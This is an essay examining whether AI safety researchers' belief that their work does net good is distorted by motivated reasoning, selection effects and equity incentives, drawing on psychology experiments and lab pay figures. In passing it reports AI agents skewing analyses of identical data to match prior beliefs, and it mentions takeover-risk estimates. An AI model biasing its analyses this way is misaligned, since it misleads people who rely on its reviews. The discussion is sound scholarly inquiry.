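# Motivated reasoning and selection effects in AI researchers' judgments of whether their own work does good or harm

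## What practitioners are judging, and why the answer is hard to check

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. In alignment research, one of its main branches, researchers try to make a system pursue what its developers and users actually want. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of the work. Universities, non-profits and government institutes do the rest.

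Practitioners, meaning these researchers and anyone else on a frontier lab's staff, usually judge that their work does more good than harm. They know the work better than anyone else, but they also earn their living from it, and many have already spent years on it. People who thought the work harmful had a reason to quit or never start. How much weight other people should give this judgment therefore depends on how practitioners reached it and whether anything would have corrected them if they were wrong.

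### The comparison with a world without the work

Practitioners are judging the sign of their work, meaning whether its total effect is good or bad, regardless of size. Work is net positive if the world goes better with it than it would have gone without it, and net negative if the world goes worse. Only one of those two worlds ever exists, so a practitioner has to imagine the other, called the counterfactual.

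"Without the work" is also ambiguous. It can mean that somebody else takes this person's job, or that nobody does the work at all. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, considers the two separately. Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it. On that basis he judges the company net positive in expectation (averaged over possible outcomes), though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he does not think his choice of job depends on whether the company is net positive, because one safety researcher's presence could do good even at a company the world would be better off without.

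Whether a job does good or harm can depend on what it is compared with. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety researchers should stay out of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A commenter objects that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and applies this argument even to jobs that advance the models' abilities. Ellen replies that this considers only one person at a time. If a whole community stopped recommending such jobs, the comparison and its result would change, because the refusal would itself warn the public.

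The same dispute has arisen over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends working on it from 2017 to 2020, partly on the grounds that other people would have adopted the method anyway. One reader replied that the work was neutral at best, because it either changed nothing, if others would have done it, or sped up the development of AI and did harm. Christiano rejected both parts of this argument. He said that most research matters by making something happen sooner or in a different way, and that the size of a harmful side effect has to be compared with the benefits. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, treats "others would do it shortly after"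 as a dangerous argument and uses Christiano's post as its example.

If someone else would have done a practitioner's work anyway, the practitioner is responsible for less of the good it does as well as less of the harm. Practitioners who assume that others would have caused the harm, but that nobody else would have supplied the benefit, are measuring the two against different counterfactuals, and will tend to conclude that their work does more good than harm whatever the facts are.

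### How safety work could help or harm

Critics point to three main routes by which safety research could do harm, each of which could also lead to good.

One possible harm of safety work comes from making models more useful. A model that follows instructions and does not insult its users is both safer and a better product. Ellen argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell more generally useful systems, which brings in money and speeds development. RLHF is the standard example, since OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The benefit is that such work fixes real misbehaviour and may be a step towards fixing worse. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, restates Christiano's position that researchers may have to solve the problems of present models first to gain the knowledge and skill that harder problems demand.

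Safety staff also help a lab recruit and compete, and one more strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Ellen cites Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic adds something to the race, but argues that a lab at the frontier is unusually well placed to show good practice in testing for danger, share credible evidence of any danger it finds, and support suitable regulation. A lab far behind the leaders could do few of these things effectively. This is a serious argument for being near the front, but every competing lab can make it.

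The remaining route to harm is false reassurance. Ellen calls this safety-washing and says that a lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to lobby politicians and attract idealistic staff. Dai describes a version that can happen without bad faith. Some safety problems are legible: company leaders and officials can understand them and are unlikely to release a system while they remain open. Others are illegible, and leaders may release a system without noticing them. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so the work has, in Dai's words, "low or even negative expected value". The corresponding good is justified reassurance or justified alarm. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it.

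One reader of the post doubted that leaders hold back releases for legible problems at all, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If open problems do not delay a release, solving them cannot bring it forward by much. Another reader distrusted the form of the argument, since it tells people to avoid an obviously good improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that people who work on making AI more capable could defend themselves the same way, by saying that they are building something good and trust others to handle it safely.

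The size of each route's effect has not been measured. Replying under Ellen's post, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed outright and said that even some non-safety roles at the labs can be the best step for some of its readers. In *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a speaker who is excited to work in AI safety still tends to put the odds of a net positive effect at "50+ε%", just above even, and expects people to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. When the good and the harm are both large and uncertain, a small error in estimating either can change which one seems larger.

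### Why experience rarely corrects the judgment

A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine because they want it finds out the next day whether they were right. Safety researchers also get quick feedback, but it is about whether the training method worked and whether reviewers liked the paper. Whether the method made the world better depends on an outcome that may be years away and will happen only once, so no one can compare it with what would have happened without the method.

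Plentiful evidence has done little to settle whether work on RLHF did good or harm. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano at first thought this far too high. But the critic was putting total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion meant an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano readily accepted. He guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic still thought that this money sped up AI development perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

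While they argued, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and the critic raised his estimate of its impact by half. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly, he took this as a sign that a company could not build a saleable product without RLHF, though he was relying on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Other readers attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window. All of this evidence concerns the size of one effect along one route. Even if everyone had agreed on the number of weeks lost, they would still have had to judge whether losing them did more harm than RLHF did good by helping later safety work.

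Whether RLHF helped depends on events still to come. In November 2026, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year. He put the risk of AI systems taking over in that time nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These events may come soon, but they will play out only once, so a good outcome will not show whether RLHF helped or people got lucky in spite of it. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* concludes that any best guess about the work's value is extremely uncertain, because such causal chains are long and many plausible worldviews conflict.

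### Motivated reasoning and its limit

Wishes have more influence on a judgment when the facts don't settle it. In motivated reasoning, wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without the person noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, gives the standard account. It counts any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive, and distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

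Kunda argues that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". The distortion happens earlier, when they search memory for facts and rules that might support the case. They do not notice that this search is one-sided, so the conclusion feels objective to them.

In an experiment that Kunda reports, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. The comparison with men matters because they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had no personal stake in the claim.

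A second experiment shows the limit. Students watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions before a quiz in which they expected him to be either their partner or their opponent. Future opponents rated him lower than future partners did. They still rated him above average, since they could hardly ignore a perfect score, but they made the score seem less impressive by attributing more of it to luck and thinking better of the average student's knowledge of history.

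Safety practitioners work under the same limit, but it constrains them less because there are many respectable arguments on either side of the question and few outcomes are as clear as a perfect score. Sincerity doesn't reliably protect them either. Kunda suspected that a strong wish to be accurate often makes the bias worse when people also want a particular answer, because they put the extra effort into a better justification. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

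Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the research since then in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. They consider the basic effect robust and report that it seems especially common where information is ambiguous. Reality limits the effect, since there is no point in believing oneself a gifted athlete if the next race will show otherwise. No comparable test shows whether safety research does good or harm.

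In their review, they are more doubtful about what the term explains. It remains unclear which wishes trigger the process, especially whether money or convenience can do so without a threat to a person's identity. It is also unclear which steps contribute most, though biased memory seems to play a small part and the best evidence concerns how people evaluate information once they have it. Most important here, researchers who study motivated reasoning often cannot tell whether a motive caused a biased judgment at all. People usually already believe what they want to be true, and a prior belief can produce the same pattern as a wish. An interpretability researcher who finds a critic's essay weak may dislike its conclusion, or may have learned good reasons to doubt it over several years in the field. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a person with well-founded beliefs is right to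 examine contrary arguments more harshly. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that measured beliefs and wishes separately and found that both affected how people rated a study's methods. Even that does not fully separate them, since the wish may be why people hold the belief.

### Three explanations of the same statement

Suppose Ruth, an interpretability researcher at a frontier lab, says, "I have thought hard about this, and I believe my work does more good than harm." Almost all her colleagues say the same.

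Ruth's work may simply be good. She read the critics, estimated how much her results would speed up development and how much they would help catch dangerous behaviour, and judged that the benefit was larger. If she had judged it smaller, she would have said so and left.

Or Ruth's reasoning may have been motivated. She read the same critics, but when an essay said that interpretability helps companies build stronger models, she looked for a flaw and found one, which is easy to do with essays of this kind. When a colleague argued that interpretability would one day expose a deceptive model, she did not look as hard. Someone checking her reasoning would find each step respectable, but with a different job she might have reached the opposite view by equally respectable steps.

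The cause may instead lie outside Ruth's reasoning. Suppose ten equally able graduates considered her job, the true effect of the work is close to zero, and each graduate estimated it honestly but with some error. Five estimates came out above zero and five below. The five graduates with positive estimates, including Ruth, took jobs at the lab, and the others went elsewhere. A visitor who asks the lab's staff will hear all five call the work net positive, though none of them reasoned in a biased way. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people observed are not a fair sample. Resignations by staff who change their minds can add to it.

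More than one of these explanations can be true. Ruth could be right about her work and also have a motive and have come through a filter, and neither the motive nor the filter would show that the work is harmful. She would say the same thing in every case, so a listener needs other evidence. If a motive is at work, confidence should rise with what a person stands to lose, as doubt about the caffeine article rose with consumption among women but not among men. If a filter is at work, a visitor to the lab will not hear the estimates of the five graduates who went elsewhere.

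## How many small favourable choices can change a sign

In the 1990s a start-up hired a consultant, who went on to publish a cost-effectiveness study of the medical device it was developing. The company paid well and provided travel and good dinners. It put no pressure on the consultant, whose contract allowed publication without the company's prior review. About ten years after the relationship ended, the consultant reread the article and noticed that nearly every choice in it had slightly favoured the device. The article's central estimate was closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each number was reasonable on its own. The consultant, who had felt objective while writing, had missed it too.

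The consultant told this story in a comment on a blog post about scientific conflicts of interest. In 2021 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), used it to argue that the movement's estimates were probably biased in the same way. The story is one person's recollection, but it shows how a motive could lead to a wrong answer without any step that a reviewer would call dishonest or careless.

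### The arithmetic of shading

Shading means choosing, at one step of an estimate, a value slightly more favourable to the conclusion one prefers. Suppose a practitioner estimates the net effect of some research by adding up 12 judgments, such as how much it speeds up AI development and how likely it is to catch a deceptive model. Benefits count as positive and harms as negative. Each judgment is uncertain, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 1. Suppose the benefits and harms exactly balance, so the true total is zero.

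If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their variances add up to 12, so the total has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.46. An unbiased practitioner will get a positive total half the time. Suppose the practitioner shades every judgment upwards by 0.3. These shifts all go the same way, so they don't cancel, and the total rises by 12 × 0.3 = 3.6, slightly more than one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of a positive total rises from 50% to about 85%.

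Nobody who inspected a single step would object to it. About 38% of honest judgments would land more than 0.3 above the truth anyway.

The number of judgments matters as well as how much each one is shaded. With *n* judgments, each shaded by *s*, the total shifts by *ns* while its random spread grows only as √*n*, so the shift measured in spreads is *s*√*n*. With 3 judgments shaded by 0.3, the chance of a positive answer is about 70%, and with 48 it is 98%. Breaking a question into more parts therefore creates more chances for shading, even though it looks like extra care.

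The effect also depends on how far the true total is from zero. In the table, only the true total changes, and it is given as a multiple of the spread, 3.46. The number of judgments stays at 12 and the shading at 0.3.

| True total | Chance of a positive answer without shading | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 85% |
| One spread below zero | 16% | 52% |
| Two spreads below zero | 2% | 17% |
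| Three spreads below zero | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Small favourable choices rarely hide harm that is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Motive matters most when it is unclear whether the work does net good or harm. That covers a fairly wide range of work, because with such choices, work whose net harm equals the typical error in the estimate still looks beneficial about half the time.

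Assuming independence may somewhat overstate the effect of shading. One mistaken belief, say about how soon advanced AI will arrive, could affect several judgments at once. Their errors would then cancel less, making the total noisier. If every pair of judgments had a correlation of 0.2, the same shading would give a positive answer about 72% of the time when the true total is zero.

Many estimates multiply numbers instead of adding them. The benefit of a safety technique might be the chance that a problem arises, times the chance that the technique catches it, times the value of catching it. The harm is a similar product. Suppose the two products have 12 factors in total, and the practitioner's choice on each one raises the estimated ratio of benefit to harm by 10%. Together, these choices multiply the ratio by 1.1¹², or about 3.1. Work that does twice as much harm as good will then seem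 to do about one and a half times as much good as harm.

### Whether analysts' leanings move their results

The arithmetic shows how much small favourable choices could change an estimate if people make them. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving many analysts the same data and question and checking whether their answers vary with their preferences.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an experiment of this kind. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be made tougher or relaxed. Every team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then chose its own methods. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results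 ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The average results hardly differed. Teams that favoured immigration found a mean effect of +0.014 on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found −0.019. The extremes differed more, with 11.9% of estimates from anti-immigration teams negative and statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone), against 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between the averages grew to 0.085, roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

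Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of this gap, including whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly net migration, and whether to include every country in the data. No single choice made much difference, but certain combinations did, and only teams with strong views used the combinations that gave the most extreme results. Shading would leave this kind of pattern. Other participants graded the designs without seeing the results, and gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views. So reviewers may notice more than the consultant's reviewers did, although these participants may also have marked designs down simply for being unusual.

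The finding is now in serious doubt. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argued that they depended on a coding error. The error effectively removed 80 estimates, from four teams, that went against the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the link between ideology and results was no longer significant. A commentary on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, traces the loss to the way Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by discipline. Their analysis compared teams within each category, so a team that was alone in its category had no comparison. Auspurg and Brüderl also estimated 84 versions of the model, and the link was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

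Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied the coding error and stood by their conclusions. Even so, a result that appears in three of 84 versions is weak evidence that the researchers' politics influenced their answers. It is also weak evidence that politics had no effect, because only nine teams opposed immigration, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Nobody disputes that the teams got very different answers from the same data by making choices they could defend, which gave them plenty of room to favour the results they preferred, whether or not they did.

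An experiment on coding errors gives firmer evidence of one way an estimate can become biased. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The candidates took a programming test in which a simple mistake was easy to make. Those who made it were randomly given either an expected or a surprising result, and they were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was surprising.

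This kind of checking can bias an estimate even if the analyst never picks a favourable number. Suppose 100 errors push an estimate towards the expected answer and 100 push it away. If the analyst catches 50 of the first group, then at the rate in the experiment they will catch 60 of the second, leaving 50 errors that push towards the expected answer and 40 that push away from it. The candidates had expectations about the result but no obvious wish for it, whereas a practitioner who also wants the work to look good has a second reason to stop checking once it does.

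### Getting the sign of one's own experience wrong

People can also misjudge the sign of an effect they have experienced themselves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

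This trial is relevant here only as evidence about self-assessment. The developers got the sign of the tools' effect wrong even though they had worked both with and without the tools, on tasks that took two hours on average, and had recorded their hours. That effect is much simpler to judge than the effect of safety research on the world.

The mistake doesn't show that the developers were reasoning from a motive. Becker and colleagues also offered to pay experts in economics and machine learning for accurate predictions of the result. These experts expected time savings of 39% and 38%, so they were further off than the developers. A general belief that AI helps may have misled everyone. The trial does show that first-hand experience of the work didn't protect the developers from a large error, which only random assignment revealed.

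The result is out of date as a measurement of AI tools. The developers mostly used a code editor with models from early 2025, whereas many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which it began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were about 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no change.

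METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

Knowing about a past misjudgment may make people more careful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the typical respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but the staff may have over-corrected, or AI may help less with the work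 they do. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Two tests for shading

A single mistake in a practitioner's favour proves little, because honest estimates contain mistakes too. The researcher who retold the consultant's story proposed checking which way the mistakes lean. If motivated reasoning is common, most errors that critics find should favour the organisation's preferred conclusion, and closer reanalysis should usually lower the estimate.

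His examples came from groups in the effective altruism movement. One was Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Three choices in its 2015 impact calculation made its impact look larger. It reduced the value of future donations by only 3.5% for each year of delay, which made lifetime pledges look more valuable than the rates of about 10% to 20% that other groups in the movement were using. It assumed that 5% of members would stop giving each year, which later looked too optimistic. It also didn't account for the fact that members it had persuaded to give, the only ones it could take credit for, would probably drop out faster than those who would have given anyway.

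Another example was 80,000 Hours, which had reviewed the career changes it took credit for. When a grant-maker's analyst asked some of the people involved in more detail what they would have done otherwise, several gave the organisation a much smaller role than it had claimed. A third example was a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. An outside reviewer estimated its cost-effectiveness to be noticeably lower than the charity had. The reviewer later pointed out that the lower figure was still large, and that the charity had drawn criticism mainly because it was open enough to publish numbers.

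The second test's result has an innocent explanation. People tend to re-examine unusually high estimates, which are the most likely to contain errors that raised them, so a closer look will lower them on average even if nobody had a motive. The first test's result depends on who looks for the errors, since critics who set out to lower an estimate will mainly look for errors that raised it. Organisations also sometimes reach unfavourable conclusions about their own work. One commenter recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, had found that its early courses achieved little and had then dropped much of the material.

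The researcher later accepted that he had not chosen his examples to be representative, and said that the theoretical parts of his essay were stronger than the empirical ones. He thought there was strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in the movement, but only some chance that it was common. He suggested that a proper study would check a representative sample of impact assessments and record the direction of their errors. None of the examples above concerns an estimate of alignment or interpretability research, and he knew of few published cost-effectiveness analyses in that area.

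In a reply to the essay, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy said that whenever he and his colleagues examined an AI-related project, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to be net negative as net positive, so they ended up funding almost entirely indirect work, such as producing knowledge and training people. If this is right, much AI work sits near the top of the table above, where shading affects the answer most. The researcher guessed that most people working on AI governance would be more positive. He thought a funder had better incentives than the people running a project, because its pride was not tied to any one grant.

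Shading would produce that difference, though the funder may simply have been too pessimistic. Moving to indirect work doesn't avoid the problem either. A programme that trains people for AI safety will do good only if their later work is good, or if the training leads them to better work.

### Outside reanalysis

The obvious remedy is to have an outsider who doesn't care about the answer make all 12 judgments afresh, without seeing the originals. The outsider will make errors too, but they will be equally likely to go in either direction, so comparing the two sets should show whether the differences mostly favour the practitioner. A reviewer who only checks whether each original judgment is reasonable will approve all 12, and the shift of 3.6 will remain.

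This requires a practitioner to have written the judgments down, and many have good reasons not to. In the discussion of the 2021 essay, one commenter who knew the AI field listed factors behind their own choice of job, including salary, freedom to choose research topics, the ability to speak publicly and the chance that an employer would shut down. To model the choice, they would have had to put research, donations and public communication in the same units, using mostly gut feelings as inputs. The commenter offered a bet at 100 to 1 that nobody could produce an adequate model in 1,000 hours of work. If the commenter is right, outsiders have no list of steps to redo. They can still question the reasons a practitioner gives, but a slight bias spread across unstated judgments will be very hard to find.

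Reanalysis may also fail to settle the matter. Auspurg and Brüderl had the full data behind the immigration study, and the original researchers still rejected their conclusions. But the exchange narrowed the dispute from whether researchers are biased to whether one way of sorting four teams was correct, which others can check.

Using AI would make reanalysis easier, but the AI would not necessarily be neutral. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical artificial data under different labels. In one task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. They were most likely to say yes when the exposure was labelled alcohol, less likely when it was labelled "exposure X" and least likely when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, which matched the beliefs they had expressed beforehand. In this task, some agents also ran different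 analyses depending on the label. More explicit instructions reduced the differences but did not remove them. An AI reviewer that already believes safety research is beneficial could therefore have the same bias as the practitioner.

Some researchers propose using bias on one side to correct bias on the other. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply this idea to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an AI system is safe enough to release. They argue that constructing a safety case "is an example of motivated reasoning", because the developer aims to show that the system is safe. For instance, a developer trying to show that a model cannot help with cyberattacks might choose test tasks unlikely to reveal that ability.

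A safety case also depends on a long series of judgments. In a small fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part, assuming that the parts were independent and all had to hold. If the developers reported 99.3% for each part when the right figure was 95%, they would overstate each part by only about four percentage points, but they would report 95% confidence in the conclusion when the right figure was about 70%.

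Barrett and colleagues compare developers to a defence lawyer, who argues one side while a prosecutor argues the other, and don't ask them to become impartial. In their proposal, the developer's team first looks for weaknesses in its own case. Colleagues outside the team then try to break it, followed by independent outsiders such as government agencies. They cite an external review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved in that review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

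Opposing biases cancel only if they are about equally strong and both sides can see the same evidence. A lab's staff know how they chose the tests and which results they left out. An outside challenger who receives only the finished safety case can criticise its argument, but may never learn about a favourable choice the developers made before writing it.

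## Salary and equity

A practitioner who would lose money by calling their work harmful might call it beneficial without believing it. A confidential survey would then reveal their doubt. If money changes what the practitioner believes, the confidential answer is biased too, and the practitioner cannot correct for it. The review by Hutmacher and colleagues left open whether money alone can trigger motivated reasoning. Experimenters test this by asking people for private estimates and paying them for accuracy, so that anyone who states something they don't believe can expect to earn less.

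### Experiments on money and belief

Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement for real money. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000.

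When students learned their role before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average $18,555 higher than the drivers'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was only $6,936. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Both groups had the same documents and the same money at stake, so most of the bias must have arisen while people read, knowing which side they wanted to win. A lab employee also knows which side they want to win when they start reading a critic's essay.

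*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested people who had nobody to bargain with, asking them to forecast a later price from charts of past prices. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, "bakers" earned more if it turned out low, and both could also earn money for an accurate forecast. Farmers forecast higher prices than bakers did, and a larger payment for accuracy did not shrink the difference. The bias gained them nothing, since their forecasts could not affect the price. Similarly, a lab's share price could influence an ordinary employee's opinion of the company, even though that private opinion has no effect on the price.

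In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a company that was up for sale, some as auditors for the buyer and others as auditors for the seller. Participants reported a value publicly and then gave a private estimate, which they were paid to make accurate. The private estimates favoured the client much as the public ones did, so the participants apparently believed what they had reported.

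Arguing for a side can have this effect even when no one is paid to take it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at two international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. After preparing but before debating, debaters had moved towards their assigned side in their attitudes, their confidence in the position and their beliefs about relevant facts, even though the researchers paid for accurate answers about those facts. Hearing the other side's arguments in the debate did not bring the two sides closer together. Lab staff also spend years arguing for an assigned side when they recruit colleagues, brief officials or explain their employer to friends.

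All four designs paid participants for accuracy, but the payment did not remove the bias in any of them. A later experiment, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024), used the threat of electric shocks instead of money as the motive for bias. Participants were worse at recognising patterns that meant a shock might follow, especially when the patterns were ambiguous, and higher pay for accuracy did not significantly help.

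Because roles were assigned at random, these results are good evidence that a stake can change a belief, but they are a poor guide to how large the change would be at a lab. The accuracy payments were small, and larger ones might have worked better. The stakes were also small, and participants had little time to think and no professional reputation to protect. Nobody has run a comparable test on lab staff. Experimenters also couldn't pay staff for accurately judging whether their work does good or harm, because there is no judge's award to compare their answers with.

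### What lab staff stand to gain or lose

Frontier labs pay much of their staff's income in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, typically four in technology start-ups, with nothing vesting in the first year. Public figures for pay are rough. One reader of Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year in 2025. In an earlier discussion, another put mid-level pay at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000, about two-thirds of it in equity.

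Shares that employees received in earlier years can be worth far more than their pay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest* (2026) describes as the largest public offering on record. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus other equity equivalent to over 1.1 billion shares. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) values the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion at the offering price, or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees.

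Large holdings by early staff raise that average. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and that 600 held more than $100 million. A typical holding is probably nearer $10 million than $44 million. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, so a $10 million holding gained about $1.7 million that day, or two to three years' pay by the readers' estimates.

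Staff cannot turn all of this into cash at once. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after Anthropic announces its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in stock who sold as much as possible both times would still have $5.5 million that depended on Anthropic's share price.

The stakes are similar at OpenAI, but the shares are harder to sell. The company filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that it would not rush the offering (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*) wrote that month that OpenAI was reportedly seeking a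 valuation above $1 trillion and that its timetable had slipped towards 2027. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in its parent, Alphabet, whose value depends on many things besides AI.

Vested and unvested equity bias different beliefs. Employees who resign keep their vested shares, so these give them no reason to think well of their own jobs, only a reason to think that the company should keep growing and that regulators should leave it alone. Resigning forfeits unvested shares, which gives employees a reason to favour any conclusion that lets them stay. This incentive is strongest just before a large vesting date, but employees can resist it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety two months before any of his equity vested. Money can also weaken the bias. Someone who has sold enough shares to live on no longer needs the salary, so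 it is easier for them to decide that the work is harmful.

Employees who plan to give their equity away still have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of equity to charity. Drake Thomas, who works there, describes a match of three to one on up to half of the equity of relatively early employees, and one to one on up to a quarter for those who joined later. An early employee with $10 million in equity who donates half keeps $5 million, and charities receive $20 million, of which $15 million comes from the company. Until the donation goes through, a fall in the share price threatens four times as much money for causes the employee cares about as for the employee. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each. People in this position can want the company to succeed for unselfish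 reasons, which are easier to mistake for impartial judgment than selfish ones.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In a November 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith gives an unusually full account of how he reached a favourable judgment of Anthropic with this sort of money on offer. He judged the company net positive in expectation because it seemed unusually likely to do the good things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the most capable models, publishing the results, and using AI systems for alignment research when the time is right. He thought these expected benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies, the speed of AI development and the risk of a dangerous release.

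He has doubts about his own argument. He notes that any comparison with a world without Anthropic has to include what the company's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic has attracted so many people who worry about safety that concentrating them there may itself do harm. He also distrusts any account of Anthropic's benefits that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

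He also raised an objection to his own future job, helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions would help little. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

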